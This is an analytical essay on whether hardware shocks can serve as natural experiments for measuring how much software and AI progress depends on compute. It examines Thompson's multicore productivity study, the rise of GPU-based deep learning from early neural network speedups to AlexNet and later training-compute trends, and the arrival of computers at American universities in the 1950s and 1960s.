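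Thompson measured success by total factor productivity, a firm's sales divided by a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials. He took each firm's average productivity growth in 2005–2007, subtracted its growth in 2002–2003, and tested whether the change was larger at sites whose software had been more parallel in 2003. He left out 2004 because Intel's announcement might have changed when firms bought computers. He also adjusted for the number of employees, software developers and PCs per employee.

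After the switch, productivity grew 0.75 percentage points a year faster at firms with one standard deviation more parallelism. In a bell-shaped distribution, a firm one standard deviation above average is ahead of about five-sixths of the others. If an average firm's productivity grew by 2% a year, the more parallel firm's would have grown by 2.75%. Thompson notes that one standard deviation is a large difference in parallelism, and that firms in the same industry may differ by less. The draft's conclusion gives a lower range of 0.5 to 0.7 points.

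A second analysis, which used more firms and compared levels of productivity instead of growth rates, found no significant difference before 2005 between firms with more parallelism and firms with less. By 2007, firms one standard deviation higher in parallelism were 1.5% more productive, about what two years of faster growth would produce. When Thompson divided firms into thirds by their parallelism in 2001, the top third's productivity rose 2.5 percentage points more than the bottom third's over the whole period, and all of that difference arose after multicore chips arrived.

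He checked the result in several ways. In a placebo test, he pretended the switch had happened in 2002 and repeated the comparison between 2001–2002 and 2002–2003. He found no effect, as one would expect if multicore chips caused the later difference. Replacing the survey scores with rankings lowered the estimate to 0.62 points. When he shuffled the labels "more parallel" and "less parallel" among firms 10,000 times, only 2.9% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. The difference also remained when he allowed each industry its own pattern of growth from year to year.

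Thompson calls the estimate a lower bound on how much Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, contributed to productivity in those years. Both groups of firms also benefited from other improvements, such as larger on-chip memories, but a difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the gains they share.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the chips caused the gap between the groups, and there are some reasons to doubt that. The computer scientists rated software as it was when they took the survey, because people in Thompson's pilot couldn't answer questions about 2004. Some of the programs they rated as parallel may therefore have become parallel only after the switch. The average score also gives a word processor that someone opens once a week the same weight as the database that runs the business.

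The timing is harder to judge. Thompson argues that the early appearance of the effect supports his explanation, because firms had no time to replace their software. But they also had little time to replace their computers. If a firm replaced a quarter of its PCs each year, and every PC it bought from May 2005 had two cores, only about 15% of its machines would have been dual-core by the end of 2005 and 65% by the end of 2007. The effect is also large compared with what firms spent on information technology, which an estimate Thompson cites puts at about 4% of revenue. A 1.5% productivity gain from software that makes better use of a second core is possible if computing is worth much more than it costs, but a finished version of the paper would need to show that nothing else set these firms apart.

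Thompson measured how much companies sold for given inputs while using antivirus programs, spreadsheets and accounting systems. Nobody in the study was trying to discover better algorithms, so his result doesn't show whether such discoveries depend on compute. A comparable study of AI research would rank groups of researchers by how parallel their methods were in 2003, then compare how fast those methods improved.

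### Surprise and unequal exposure

The first condition for an informative hardware shock is that it comes as a surprise, and this episode meets it well. Intel had promised 10 GHz processors two years before it gave up on 4 GHz. Someone at Intel told Thompson in an interview that neither Intel nor Microsoft had wanted to switch to multicore chips, and that physics had forced them to. The two companies began working together on multicore software only in 2005, and Intel released its first tools to help programmers write parallel code between 2007 and 2009.

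Thompson admits that the heat problem was already known. Anyone could have plotted the rising power of each new chip. But engineers had overcome an earlier build-up of heat in the 1980s, so programmers had some reason to expect them to do it again.

The date of the shock is less clear. *The MANYCORE Revolution* says performance growth began to flatten in 2002, and Thompson notes that one widely used chart puts the break in 2003, but he counts both years as pre-shock. This may not matter much for his comparison, because slower growth in clock speeds hurt parallel and serial programs alike. Parallel software's advantage began when chips with a second core went on sale.

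Firms met the second condition, unequal exposure, because they had chosen their software for reasons other than parallelism. Thompson compares their level of parallelism to a "frozen accident". A company that needs a customer database can't switch to a spreadsheet just because spreadsheets run better on two cores. The differences also faded as suppliers rewrote their programs. Wall Street traders had asked Microsoft for a version of Excel that could spread their simulations over several cores, and Microsoft included this in Office 2007, so every buyer got it. Once Thompson allowed for industry trends, the advantage of parallel software grew less between 2005 and 2007, which he thinks may mean that the laggards were starting to catch up.

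AI researchers bought much the same processors as everyone else, so how much the end of Dennard scaling affected them depended on their methods. They could use the extra cores if their programs consisted of many independent calculations, but not if each step had to finish before the next could start.

### How large was the shock?

The third condition is that researchers know the size of the shock. Estimates for the end of Dennard scaling range from a severe slowdown to hardly any.

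The severe estimate comes from tests of how fast processors run standard programs. Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018) reports that performance on one widely used set of tests improved by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22% a year afterwards. A tenfold speedup takes five and a half years at the first rate and more than eleven at the second.

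Price data also show a slowdown, but put the worst of it later. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a price index for microprocessors that is meant to adjust for quality. Thompson and Spanuth report that it fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, by 29% a year from 2004 to 2008 and by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. At those rates, the performance a dollar could buy grew by 92% a year in the first period, still about 40% a year in the second and 9% a year in the third.

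In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Kenneth Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year while the old trend lasted. He built his own price index for Intel's desktop processors, using list and retail prices and adjusting for each chip's detailed characteristics. The index also supports the view that price declines slowed markedly in the decade or so before he wrote.

Other economists doubted that the official price index captured how much chips were improving. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* reports that engineering measures of chips' capabilities and tests of their performance on various computing tasks showed no slowdown. Stephen Oliner of the American Enterprise Institute, who studied the question with David Byrne of the Federal Reserve and a co-author, said that the index made little sense for an industry that still seemed technologically dynamic. If he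 is right, the official figure of 8% misses much of the improvement. Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton also find that the cost of computation kept falling until the mid-2010s.

Much of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. A test that runs mostly on one core will show a sharp slowdown after 2004, because single cores have nearly stopped getting faster, but a test that keeps every core busy will not. Thompson mentions that scores on LINPACK, a test that solves large systems of equations and splits almost perfectly across cores, stayed on the same trend when multicore chips arrived. Transistors also kept getting smaller and cheaper for some years after clock speeds stalled. The slowdown Flamm describes is mainly from the later period, when those improvements began to falter too.

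The end of Dennard scaling was a large shock to the speed of a single core but a small one to the cost of a calculation. This makes it awkward to use for studying AI progress, because compute in that debate usually means the number of calculations. Throughout 2004 to 2007, researchers could keep buying more calculations for their money, but only those with parallel programs could use them. If progress slowed among researchers with serial programs, that would show what happens when researchers cannot use extra calculations, which may differ from what happens when they cannot buy them.

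### Rewriting software to make up for slower chips

The event clearly fails the fourth condition, that the shock should affect software only through the amount of compute people have. Multicore chips also changed which programs were worth writing. In 2005, Herb Sutter, who chaired the committee for the C++ programming language, told programmers in *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software* that the "free lunch" of automatic speed-ups was ending. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) made the same point at length. Further gains would have to come from programs that divide their work into separate calculations with little need to communicate, and much existing software was badly suited to that.

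The slowdown also made other kinds of chip more attractive. Thompson and Spanuth explain this with a model in which a buyer chooses between a specialised chip and a series of ordinary ones that improve every few years. If ordinary processors become 52% faster each year, a specialised chip that starts out ten times as fast loses its lead in five and a half years. If they improve by 22% a year, the specialised chip stays ahead for more than eleven years, which gives its designers much longer to recover their costs. Some programmers therefore turned to graphics chips, which got round the limit for calculations that split into thousands of parts. If a field improved its methods quickly after 2004, the shock may have helped it by pushing people towards better-suited hardware.

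Software progress should have slowed after 2004 if finding better methods depends on faster machines. But it could also have sped up, because waiting for faster chips now brought much less, which gave programmers a new reason to work on speed. Thompson asked someone at Intel why firms had so rarely rewritten their programs for parallel machines before, though supercomputers with many processors had existed for decades. The answer was that a firm would have had to want the speed badly enough not to wait a few years for faster chips.

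Programmers could speed up their software by rewriting it for several cores, as the film studio DreamWorks did. Each new Shrek film took twice as much computing power as the one before, a pattern the studio called "Shrek's Law", but new processors had hardly sped up its animation software for several years. In 2008, with help from Intel, the studio began rewriting large parts of the software, which made it 70% faster overall. Fluid simulations, which are easy to split across cores, gained more.

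This was performance engineering, which means changing a program to make better use of the machine it runs on. It isn't always software progress under the definition used for AI models. A program that spreads its calculations over four cores finishes sooner but still does the same number of calculations. Some of DreamWorks' other changes may have reduced that number, and the 70% figure doesn't separate the effect of doing fewer calculations from the effect of using the hardware better.

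The rewriting made up for a good part of the lost hardware progress. Had processors kept improving by 52% a year instead of 22%, they would have been about 2.4 times as fast after four years as they were. The rewritten software was 1.7 times as fast as before, though this compares a standard test with one studio's code. At the old rate of hardware improvement, DreamWorks would have got the same 70% speedup by waiting about fifteen months and buying new computers, and could have done so again fifteen months later. A studio can convert a serial program to a parallel one only once. After that, each new generation of chips helps again if it has more cores and the program can use them.

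Rewriting software is expensive too. Thompson and Spanuth assume that adapting programs to specialised chips costs $11 per line of code, which is about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million for Microsoft Office, which has around 45 million lines. Rewriting for several cores may cost less, but the figures give some idea why most companies would wait for their suppliers to do it. Skilled labour could replace some of the missing hardware progress, but it would be expensive and the gains would be delayed by a few years.

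Chess has one of the few records long enough to check whether programmers also began finding better algorithms at a different rate. The Swedish list that rated Rebel in 1996 gives the strength of the leading engines year by year. If programmers had depended heavily on faster single cores, progress should have flattened after 2004, and if they had worked harder to compensate, it should have sped up. The yearly best ratings show no large break in either direction. The most unusual year is 2008, when the top rating rose by as much as it normally did in four years. But part of that jump came from the testers' move to new hardware, so it isn't good evidence that programming suddenly improved.

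This is weak evidence. There is no comparison group of chess engines unaffected by the change in hardware. The ratings also combine the speed of the test machines with the quality of the programs, so a modest speed-up in one could mask a modest slowdown in the other.

Chess programmers may also have lost less research compute than the stalled clock speeds suggest. The fast games that Stockfish's developers use to test changes are independent of one another, so even if the engine uses only one core, four cores can play four games at a time and finish a test in about a quarter of the time. A programmer who tested changes this way in 2006 could run more experiments on each new generation of chips, as before. The steady ratings are therefore compatible with the view that finding better software takes a great deal of compute. A study of machine-learning researchers in these years would have the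 same problem if they spent most of their compute on many small, separate trials.

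## The arrival of general-purpose computing on graphics chips

While single processors stalled, graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw the images in video games, kept getting faster. In the 2000s, a few researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers called weights. Game players had paid for the chips, so the arrival of GPUs might serve as a natural experiment in which AI researchers got much more compute for reasons unrelated to AI.

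### Why a game chip suits a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and outputs one number that depends on the total. If 1,000 units each receive 1,000 numbers, the layer needs a million multiplications. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough arithmetic circuits could do them all at once.

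Most networks learn by backpropagation. The program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. This takes more multiplications of the same kind.

Drawing a picture is a similar job, because a chip can work out the colour of each pixel separately. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, explain how this led to a different kind of chip. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has to finish single tasks quickly, so its designers use much of the chip's area for circuits that speed them up, such as those that predict the next instructions. People playing a game don't notice if one pixel is late as long as the whole picture appears on time, so GPU designers leave out most of those circuits and fit in more arithmetic units. The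 CPU that Lee and colleagues examined had 4 cores running at 3.2 GHz, while the GPU, Nvidia's GTX 280, had 240 much simpler units running at 1.3 GHz.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes essays from the early 1980s which argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism. Over the next two decades, several groups built special hardware for AI, but most of it was better suited to logic programs. The few promising neural-network chips cost too much to keep improving, because a new generation of chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and AI researchers were too small a market to pay for that. GPU makers could spread the cost over everyone who bought a graphics card for games.

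### Early speed-ups

In *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004), Oh and Jung ran the neural network in a text-detection system on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro graphics card, which made it 20 times as fast. They combined many inputs into one large matrix multiplication, which kept all of the card's units busy.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traces the case for training large models on GPUs to a 2005 paper by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard. In that paper, a two-layer network trained a little over 3 times as fast on a GPU as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. By 2006, another group had trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on a GPU.

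Graphics cards were hard to program at first. Until 2007, programmers had to translate every calculation into graphics operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). Two changes at Nvidia made this unnecessary. In 2006, the company replaced its separate units for different drawing tasks with a single type of core that could do a wider range of work (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2007, it produced the first version of CUDA, which let people program those cores in a language similar to C.

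Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data, on a GTX 280 GPU. The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains for the largest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. The earlier deep belief networks they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

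To get these gains, they had to redesign their programs around the card. Copying data to and from it was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training. The gain also depended on the network's design, and it dropped to about tenfold when the network split the work into many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

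### Why Intel measured a much smaller gain

In 2010, Lee and colleagues at Intel tested 14 kinds of calculation on a CPU and a GPU, using well-tuned programs for each. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average, whereas earlier studies had claimed speedups of 10 to 1,000 times. Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network, ran 3.9 times as fast on the GPU. Convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, ran 2.8 times as fast. The largest speedup was 14.9 times, for a collision-detection program that could use one of the GPU's special graphics circuits, while sorting was slower on the GPU.

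Many of the earlier studies had compared carefully written GPU code with unoptimised CPU code. Intel's chip had four cores, and each could operate on four numbers at once, so a program that used one core and handled one number at a time reached only a sixteenth of the chip's peak speed. The GPU's peak was between 3 and 9 times that of the whole CPU, depending on how well a program could combine multiplications with additions. Compared with a CPU running the unoptimised program, the GPU could seem 50 to 150 times as fast.

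Intel sold CPUs, so it had an obvious interest in this result. Nvidia's spokesman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*, replied that the real myth was that any developer could easily get good performance from a multi-core CPU. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that Intel had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. That is a fair complaint about what buyers could get in 2010, but the GPU's age doesn't explain the gap between Intel's result and the neural-network results, because Raina and colleagues used the same GPU. Doubts about the largest claims also came from Georgia Tech, in a paper called *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, which Feldman (2010) reported on in *GPU Computing II*.

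Raina and colleagues used the faster of two highly optimised libraries for matrix multiplication on the CPU, and they included the time spent copying data to the card, which Lee and colleagues left out. But their CPU had only two cores. If each core could do as much per clock cycle as one of Intel's, the GPU's peak was at most about 18 times the CPU's. A 72-fold gain then means the CPU ran at no more than a quarter of its peak.

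Intel's figure better measures the chips themselves, but the larger figures are closer to what researchers gained in practice. Someone who could write good CUDA code but had no time to tune a CPU program got the whole 70-fold improvement, though only part of it came from the faster chip and the rest came from using that chip well.

### An old algorithm on a new chip

Cireşan and colleagues came closest to testing an old algorithm on new hardware. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The best earlier results had come from increasingly elaborate methods. In 2003, a plain network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) misclassified 0.70% of the test digits, while a convolutional network misclassified 0.40%. By 2006, a method that first trained each layer on unlabelled data had reached 0.39%.

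They asked whether a plain network would do as well if it were much bigger. They trained five networks with ordinary backpropagation on a GTX 280. The GPU made the main part of training 40 times as fast, so the last column of the table shows how long each network would have taken at one-fortieth of the speed.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Error on test digits | Time on the GPU | Time at 1/40 of the speed |
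|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

The best network set a record low error rate of 0.35%. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the most successful future methods to combine both. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the four researchers, later attributed the record mainly to computing power.

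The claim to have beaten every other method is weaker than it looks, because an error rate of 0.35% means 35 wrong digits and the previous record was 39, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over the plain network of 2003, which got 70 wrong, is clear. From those 70 errors, more elaborate methods on the processors of the time had brought the number down to 39, and a simple method on a GPU brought it down to 35. Fichte and colleagues found a similar near-tie between new logic solvers on an old machine and old solvers on a new one.

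However, part of the algorithm was more recent. Cireşan and colleagues slightly distorted every training image at each pass, using in part a technique published in 2003, so the network almost never saw the same image twice. They say this is why a network with 12 million weights could learn from 60,000 images without merely memorising them. The hardware therefore helped only in combination with a way to produce more training data. That method works better for digits than for many other things, because stretching a digit slightly doesn't change which digit it is.

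The 40-fold speed-up needs the same caution as the other early figures. Cireşan and colleagues say that splitting the work across CPU cores would be difficult, and that vector instructions, which handle four numbers at once, would make the CPU program at most four times as fast. This suggests that they compared the GPU with a program that used neither multiple cores nor vector instructions. If so, a program that made perfect use of both on their four-core CPU would have been 16 times as fast, and the GPU would have been only 2.5 times as fast as that. Nobody was likely to write such a program, because the weights changed after every image and each update had to finish before the next could start.

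The GPU also gave the group more research compute. Training all five networks took 15 days. At one-fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about 20 months, and few people would have spent that long testing a method widely considered outdated. The faster hardware also let the group try new methods. The follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported a GPU speedup of more than 50-fold and combined several networks, each trained on digits with a different adjustment for slant and width.

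### What each side can claim about AlexNet

AlexNet, the network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in September 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming GPUs. The correct label was among its top five guesses for about 85% of the test images, compared with 74% for the next best entry. The three researchers also used some fairly new techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training to make memorisation harder.

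The first argument for hardware is that the main ideas are old. Hooker notes that researchers described deep convolutional networks in 1982 and trained them with backpropagation in 1989, but the field took about three decades from the first algorithmic advances to accept deep networks as promising. She attributes the delay to CPUs, which were badly suited to the work. They had to fetch data through a single channel to memory, so they spent much of their time waiting during large matrix multiplications. The MNIST record supports her by showing that an old method could compete with the best once it ran on a fast enough machine.

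But GPUs had been available for years by 2012. Sevilla and colleagues point out that AlexNet wasn't the first large network, the first deep one or the first to train on a GPU, and that earlier networks had already beaten the competition on other tasks. Raina and colleagues had trained a network with about 100 million weights on a GPU in 2009, so a supporter of the software explanation can ask what changed after that. A large part of the answer is ImageNet, which supplied enough labelled photographs for a big network to learn from. Better data usually counts as software, although here much of the progress came from people labelling pictures.

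GPUs weren't strictly necessary for training large networks, either. At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Hooker reports that a year later another group solved the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. If the two runs took equally long, each GPU did the work of about 1,000 four-core CPUs. Chip speed can't explain such a large ratio, and much of it probably came from better programming and from avoiding the delays when many machines exchange data. GPUs clearly did let people without a thousand machines train networks at this scale.

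AlexNet's success can't be divided neatly among the GPUs, the dataset and the new techniques. If it would have failed without any one of them, each could be credited with the whole success.

### Training compute after 2010

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable machine-learning systems published between 1952 and 2022. Before 2010, it doubled about every 21 months (confidence interval 17 to 29). Afterwards it doubled about every 6 months (4 to 9), excluding a separate group of exceptionally large models that appeared from late 2015. The acceleration is well outside the statistical error. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's computing demand doubles every 6 to 10 months, which suggests that growth has stayed fast or slowed somewhat.

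Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable jump in training compute as the new era began, and their growth rates barely change if that era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. This is surprising, because if researchers had simply swapped CPUs for GPUs, compute should have jumped once and then continued to grow at the speed of chip improvement. The study may have missed a jump, because it included only 19 systems from before 2010 and its estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of two. A tenfold jump would also be hard to distinguish from the new trend, which produces that much growth in 19 months.

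GPUs haven't improved nearly fast enough to explain the lasting acceleration. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.67 years (51% growth a year) for calculations with 32-bit numbers, and every 1.43 years (62% a year) with the shorter 16-bit numbers that many AI programs use. At these rates, faster chips account for only about 28 to 33% of the doublings in training compute since 2010. The rest came from using more chips, running them for longer and keeping them busier.

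Most of the growth in compute therefore came from larger budgets and greater effort. Sevilla and colleagues likewise attribute the very large models that appeared from 2015 to corporations with more money to spend. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, cost an estimated $35 million to train. If we divide progress between compute and software and then call the compute share "chips", we credit chip designers with growth that investors paid for. GPUs may still have prompted the spending, since companies had little reason to buy machines for deep learning until it worked.

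Chips also became more expensive, with release prices doubling about every five years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. If the price and speed figures describe the same chips, 32-bit calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, more slowly than speed itself. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so programs that constantly move data gained less than those that reuse data already on the chip.

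All of the figures from Sevilla and colleagues cover only the final training run of each system and leave out research compute.

### Were researchers short of ideas or of computers?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that around 2011 progress "felt constrained primarily by algorithms" (quoted in Willison, 2024), and that he wouldn't have been sure what to do with a computer ten times as big. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, changed his view by showing that training a bigger model of the same kind improved it on many practical tasks. He would now know exactly what to do with the bigger computer, and would then ask for more.

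How useful a bigger computer seems depends on the methods people use. If a program stops improving after a few hours on a desktop machine, a faster machine only gets it to the same level sooner. The programmer of the old chess engine Rebel could reasonably have concluded that compute was no longer the problem, though newer engines could make good use of the same machines.

Researchers who trained large neural networks were already complaining about their computers. In 2009, Raina and colleagues called the difficulty of training large models "a severe limitation", and said slow algorithms were forcing people to use small models or fewer examples. Karpathy's recollection is therefore useful evidence of how the field felt to him, and probably to many others, but it doesn't show whether those researchers would have chosen different methods if they had started their careers with faster machines.

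Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote systems of logical rules, which suited the programming languages and machines of the time. Deep networks did not, and they succeeded later, when GPUs arrived.

Some of today's ideas may be losing the lottery too. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks such as their trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), GPUs sped up research by concentrating effort on methods they could run, such as AlexNet, but may have delayed better methods they could not run.

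Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. A method that runs badly on a GPU may also be a bad method, and the eventual success of deep networks doesn't mean that capsule networks will succeed too. Her claim that CPUs made it impossible to train networks with many layers is also too strong, since Google trained such a network on CPUs in 2012. The more modest claim, that hardware affects which ideas people find worth pursuing, fits the history well.

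### How good a natural experiment was it?

GPUs only partly meet the condition of surprise. They came from outside AI, and few AI researchers in 2000 would have expected a chip made for games to matter to them. But the change was slow. AlexNet came five years after CUDA and eight years after Oh and Jung's paper. A before-and-after comparison needs a date, and 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2012 are all defensible. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers commonly trained large models on GPUs by then, and speech recognition was already moving to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

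Exposure to GPUs was unequal, but largely by choice. Anyone could buy a graphics card, and the first to do so expected their methods to benefit and had the skill to program it. If they then progressed faster than others, their skill or the promise of their ideas might explain some of the difference. It would be better to compare fields by how well their main algorithms suited GPUs before anyone had adopted the chips, much as Thompson ranked software by how parallel it was. Algorithms did differ in this respect, since Intel found that a GPU sped up matrix multiplication almost fourfold but made sorting slower. Integer programming, whose leading solvers still ran on CPUs in 2020, might serve as one of the less exposed fields.

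The size of the shock is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Lee and colleagues' results imply a speedup of 3 or 4 times for neural network operations, while Raina and colleagues' imply up to 72 times. The right figure depends on how well a researcher would otherwise have programmed a CPU, which varied between groups.

The arrival of general-purpose computing on GPUs most clearly violates the last condition, that a shock should affect software only through the amount of compute. GPUs sped up some calculations but not others, which changed the direction of research as well as its pace. Researchers who then improved deep networks were developing software for GPUs, some of which would be of little use on the CPUs of 2005. Christiano wanted to measure this kind of adaptation to hardware in chess.

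AI research also began to influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct the design of hardware, and recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of chips before these are widely available. Nvidia added hardware support for 16-bit calculations in 2016 and special circuits for multiplying small matrices in 2017, both of which speed up AI programs. From about then on, progress in AI was helping to cause progress in chips, so later GPUs can't serve as an outside shock.

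### Who published after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used the event to study who gains when research starts to need expensive machines. They treated the 2012 ImageNet contest as the shock, arguing that researchers hadn't expected GPUs to become so important. Their data cover 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences.

To estimate what would have happened without deep learning, they used conferences in areas that it had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing. Their method, generalised synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison group from these conferences' publication records. The difference between this group and the real AI conferences after 2012 is the estimated effect.

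Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison predicted. That is a large change relative to their average of 23 a year per conference across computer science. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more than predicted, while those ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301–500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed call the underlying difference in access to machines the "compute divide".

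These figures measure who publishes, so they don't show whether the field as a whole progressed faster, slower or at the same pace. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. If deep learning drew researchers from software engineering into AI, their move would both lower the count in the comparison group and raise it at the AI conferences.

The figures also don't separate compute from the other advantages companies had. Ahmed and Wahed mention private datasets and high salaries, and they cite a count showing that large firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. To support the compute explanation, they analysed the words in the papers and found that companies wrote more about deep learning than universities did. But hiring most of the deep learning experts would have produced the same pattern even if every university had owned the same machines.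 To isolate the effect of compute, a study would have to compare groups whose access to machines changed while their staff and data stayed much the same.

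## When some researchers had the machines and others did not

The effect of compute is easier to measure when only some researchers get a new machine, because the others show roughly what would have happened without it. Computers in American universities in the 1950s and 1960s allow a better comparison of this kind than GPUs, which anyone could buy. A UNIVAC I, one of the first computers on sale, cost $1.5 million in 1951 (about $15 million today), so a scientist's access depended mostly on which university employed them.

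### Computers arrive on campus

*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traced 2,200 computer installations at 184 American research universities, using 82 surveys from the period and university archives. The first of these universities got a digital computer in 1951, and by 1969 they all had one.

Similar universities often got their first computer years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago didn't get one until May 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Universities without a computer couldn't easily use one elsewhere. Researchers at Oregon State could send work to a machine in Los Angeles, but only for an hour or so a day, and some of them had to travel there to fix their programs. This makes the comparison more reliable,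 because sharing would have narrowed the gap between universities with and without computers.

Some subjects also had much more use for a computer than others. Aldighieri and Malpassi ranked 252 subfields by the share of their papers from 1940 to 1944 that mentioned calculation by hand, mechanical calculators or traditional numerical methods. They called a subfield exposed if it ranked above the median for its broad area of science. They used years before digital computers existed because a subfield booming in 1960 for other reasons would probably have used more computers too. The ranking predicts later computer use fairly well in the physical and social sciences, but poorly in the life and health sciences.

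### Three subtractions

The study uses a "triple difference", which combines differences between universities with differences between subfields. Suppose one university installs a computer in 1953 and another has none until 1965. The table uses made-up figures to show how much each university's output of papers grew between 1952 and 1963.

| Growth in papers, 1952–1963 | Computer from 1953 | No computer until 1965 |
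|---|---|---|
| Exposed subfields | 80% | 50% |
| Unexposed subfields | 50% | 40% |
| Difference | 30 points | 10 points |

Each growth figure already comes from one subtraction, later output minus earlier output. The second subtracts the growth of the unexposed subfields from that of the exposed ones within each university, leaving 30 points at one and 10 at the other. This removes the effect of anything that helped a whole university equally, such as a rich donor. The third subtracts the 10 points from the 30, leaving 20, which removes the effect of anything that helped the exposed subfields everywhere, such as a nationwide rise in spending on physics.

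The remaining 20 points measure the effect of the computer only if, without the computer, the difference between exposed and unexposed subfields would have changed by the same amount at both universities. A grant that paid for both a computer and three new numerical analysts would violate this assumption.

Aldighieri and Malpassi compared each university only with others that had no computer yet. A conventional regression would also have included universities that already had one in the comparison group. If their output was still rising because of their computers, the regression would have treated that rise as normal growth and subtracted it. In this dataset, this error reversed the sign of the estimated effects.

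Their choice makes long-run effects harder to estimate. Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so an estimate of the effect ten years after installation can only use universities that installed one by about 1958. The comparison group shrinks to those that still had none a decade later, which may have differed from the early adopters in other ways.

### Ten years after installation

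After ten years, a computer had raised the output of exposed subfields in the physical sciences by about 15% relative to unexposed ones, and their citations per paper by about 22%. In the social sciences, the figures were about 10% and 32%. There was no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where the ranking by hand calculation poorly predicted who would use a computer.

A relative gain could mean that the exposed subfields grew or that the others shrank. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also estimated the effect on each subfield separately, by comparing universities with and without computers. Both groups grew after installation. Subfields near the top of the ranking (the 90th percentile) published about 31% more papers, and those near the bottom (the 10th percentile) about 17% more. A 17% gain is surprisingly large for subjects that had done little calculation. Computers may have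 helped almost everyone, or universities may have tended to buy them when they were expanding anyway. The triple difference is more trustworthy because an expansion that benefited all subfields equally would cancel out.

The kind of research changed too. A larger share of papers presented new methods or simulations, and a smaller share reported empirical work, although the number of empirical papers kept rising. Most of the growth in methods papers was in algorithms and numerical techniques. This is the study's closest evidence on whether finding better software takes compute, and it suggests that access to a machine led people to work on better ways of using it.

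### Old ideas waiting for a machine

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that science had been short of computation, not ideas. Their clearest example is weather forecasting. Lewis Fry Richardson set out how to calculate a forecast in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough until a team used a digital computer in 1950. Papers that mentioned computers also drew more on old and neglected work. On average, their oldest reference was 1.3 years older than that of comparable papers. The speed of the gains also fits this explanation, since researchers who lacked ideas would probably have needed longer to think of some and publish them.

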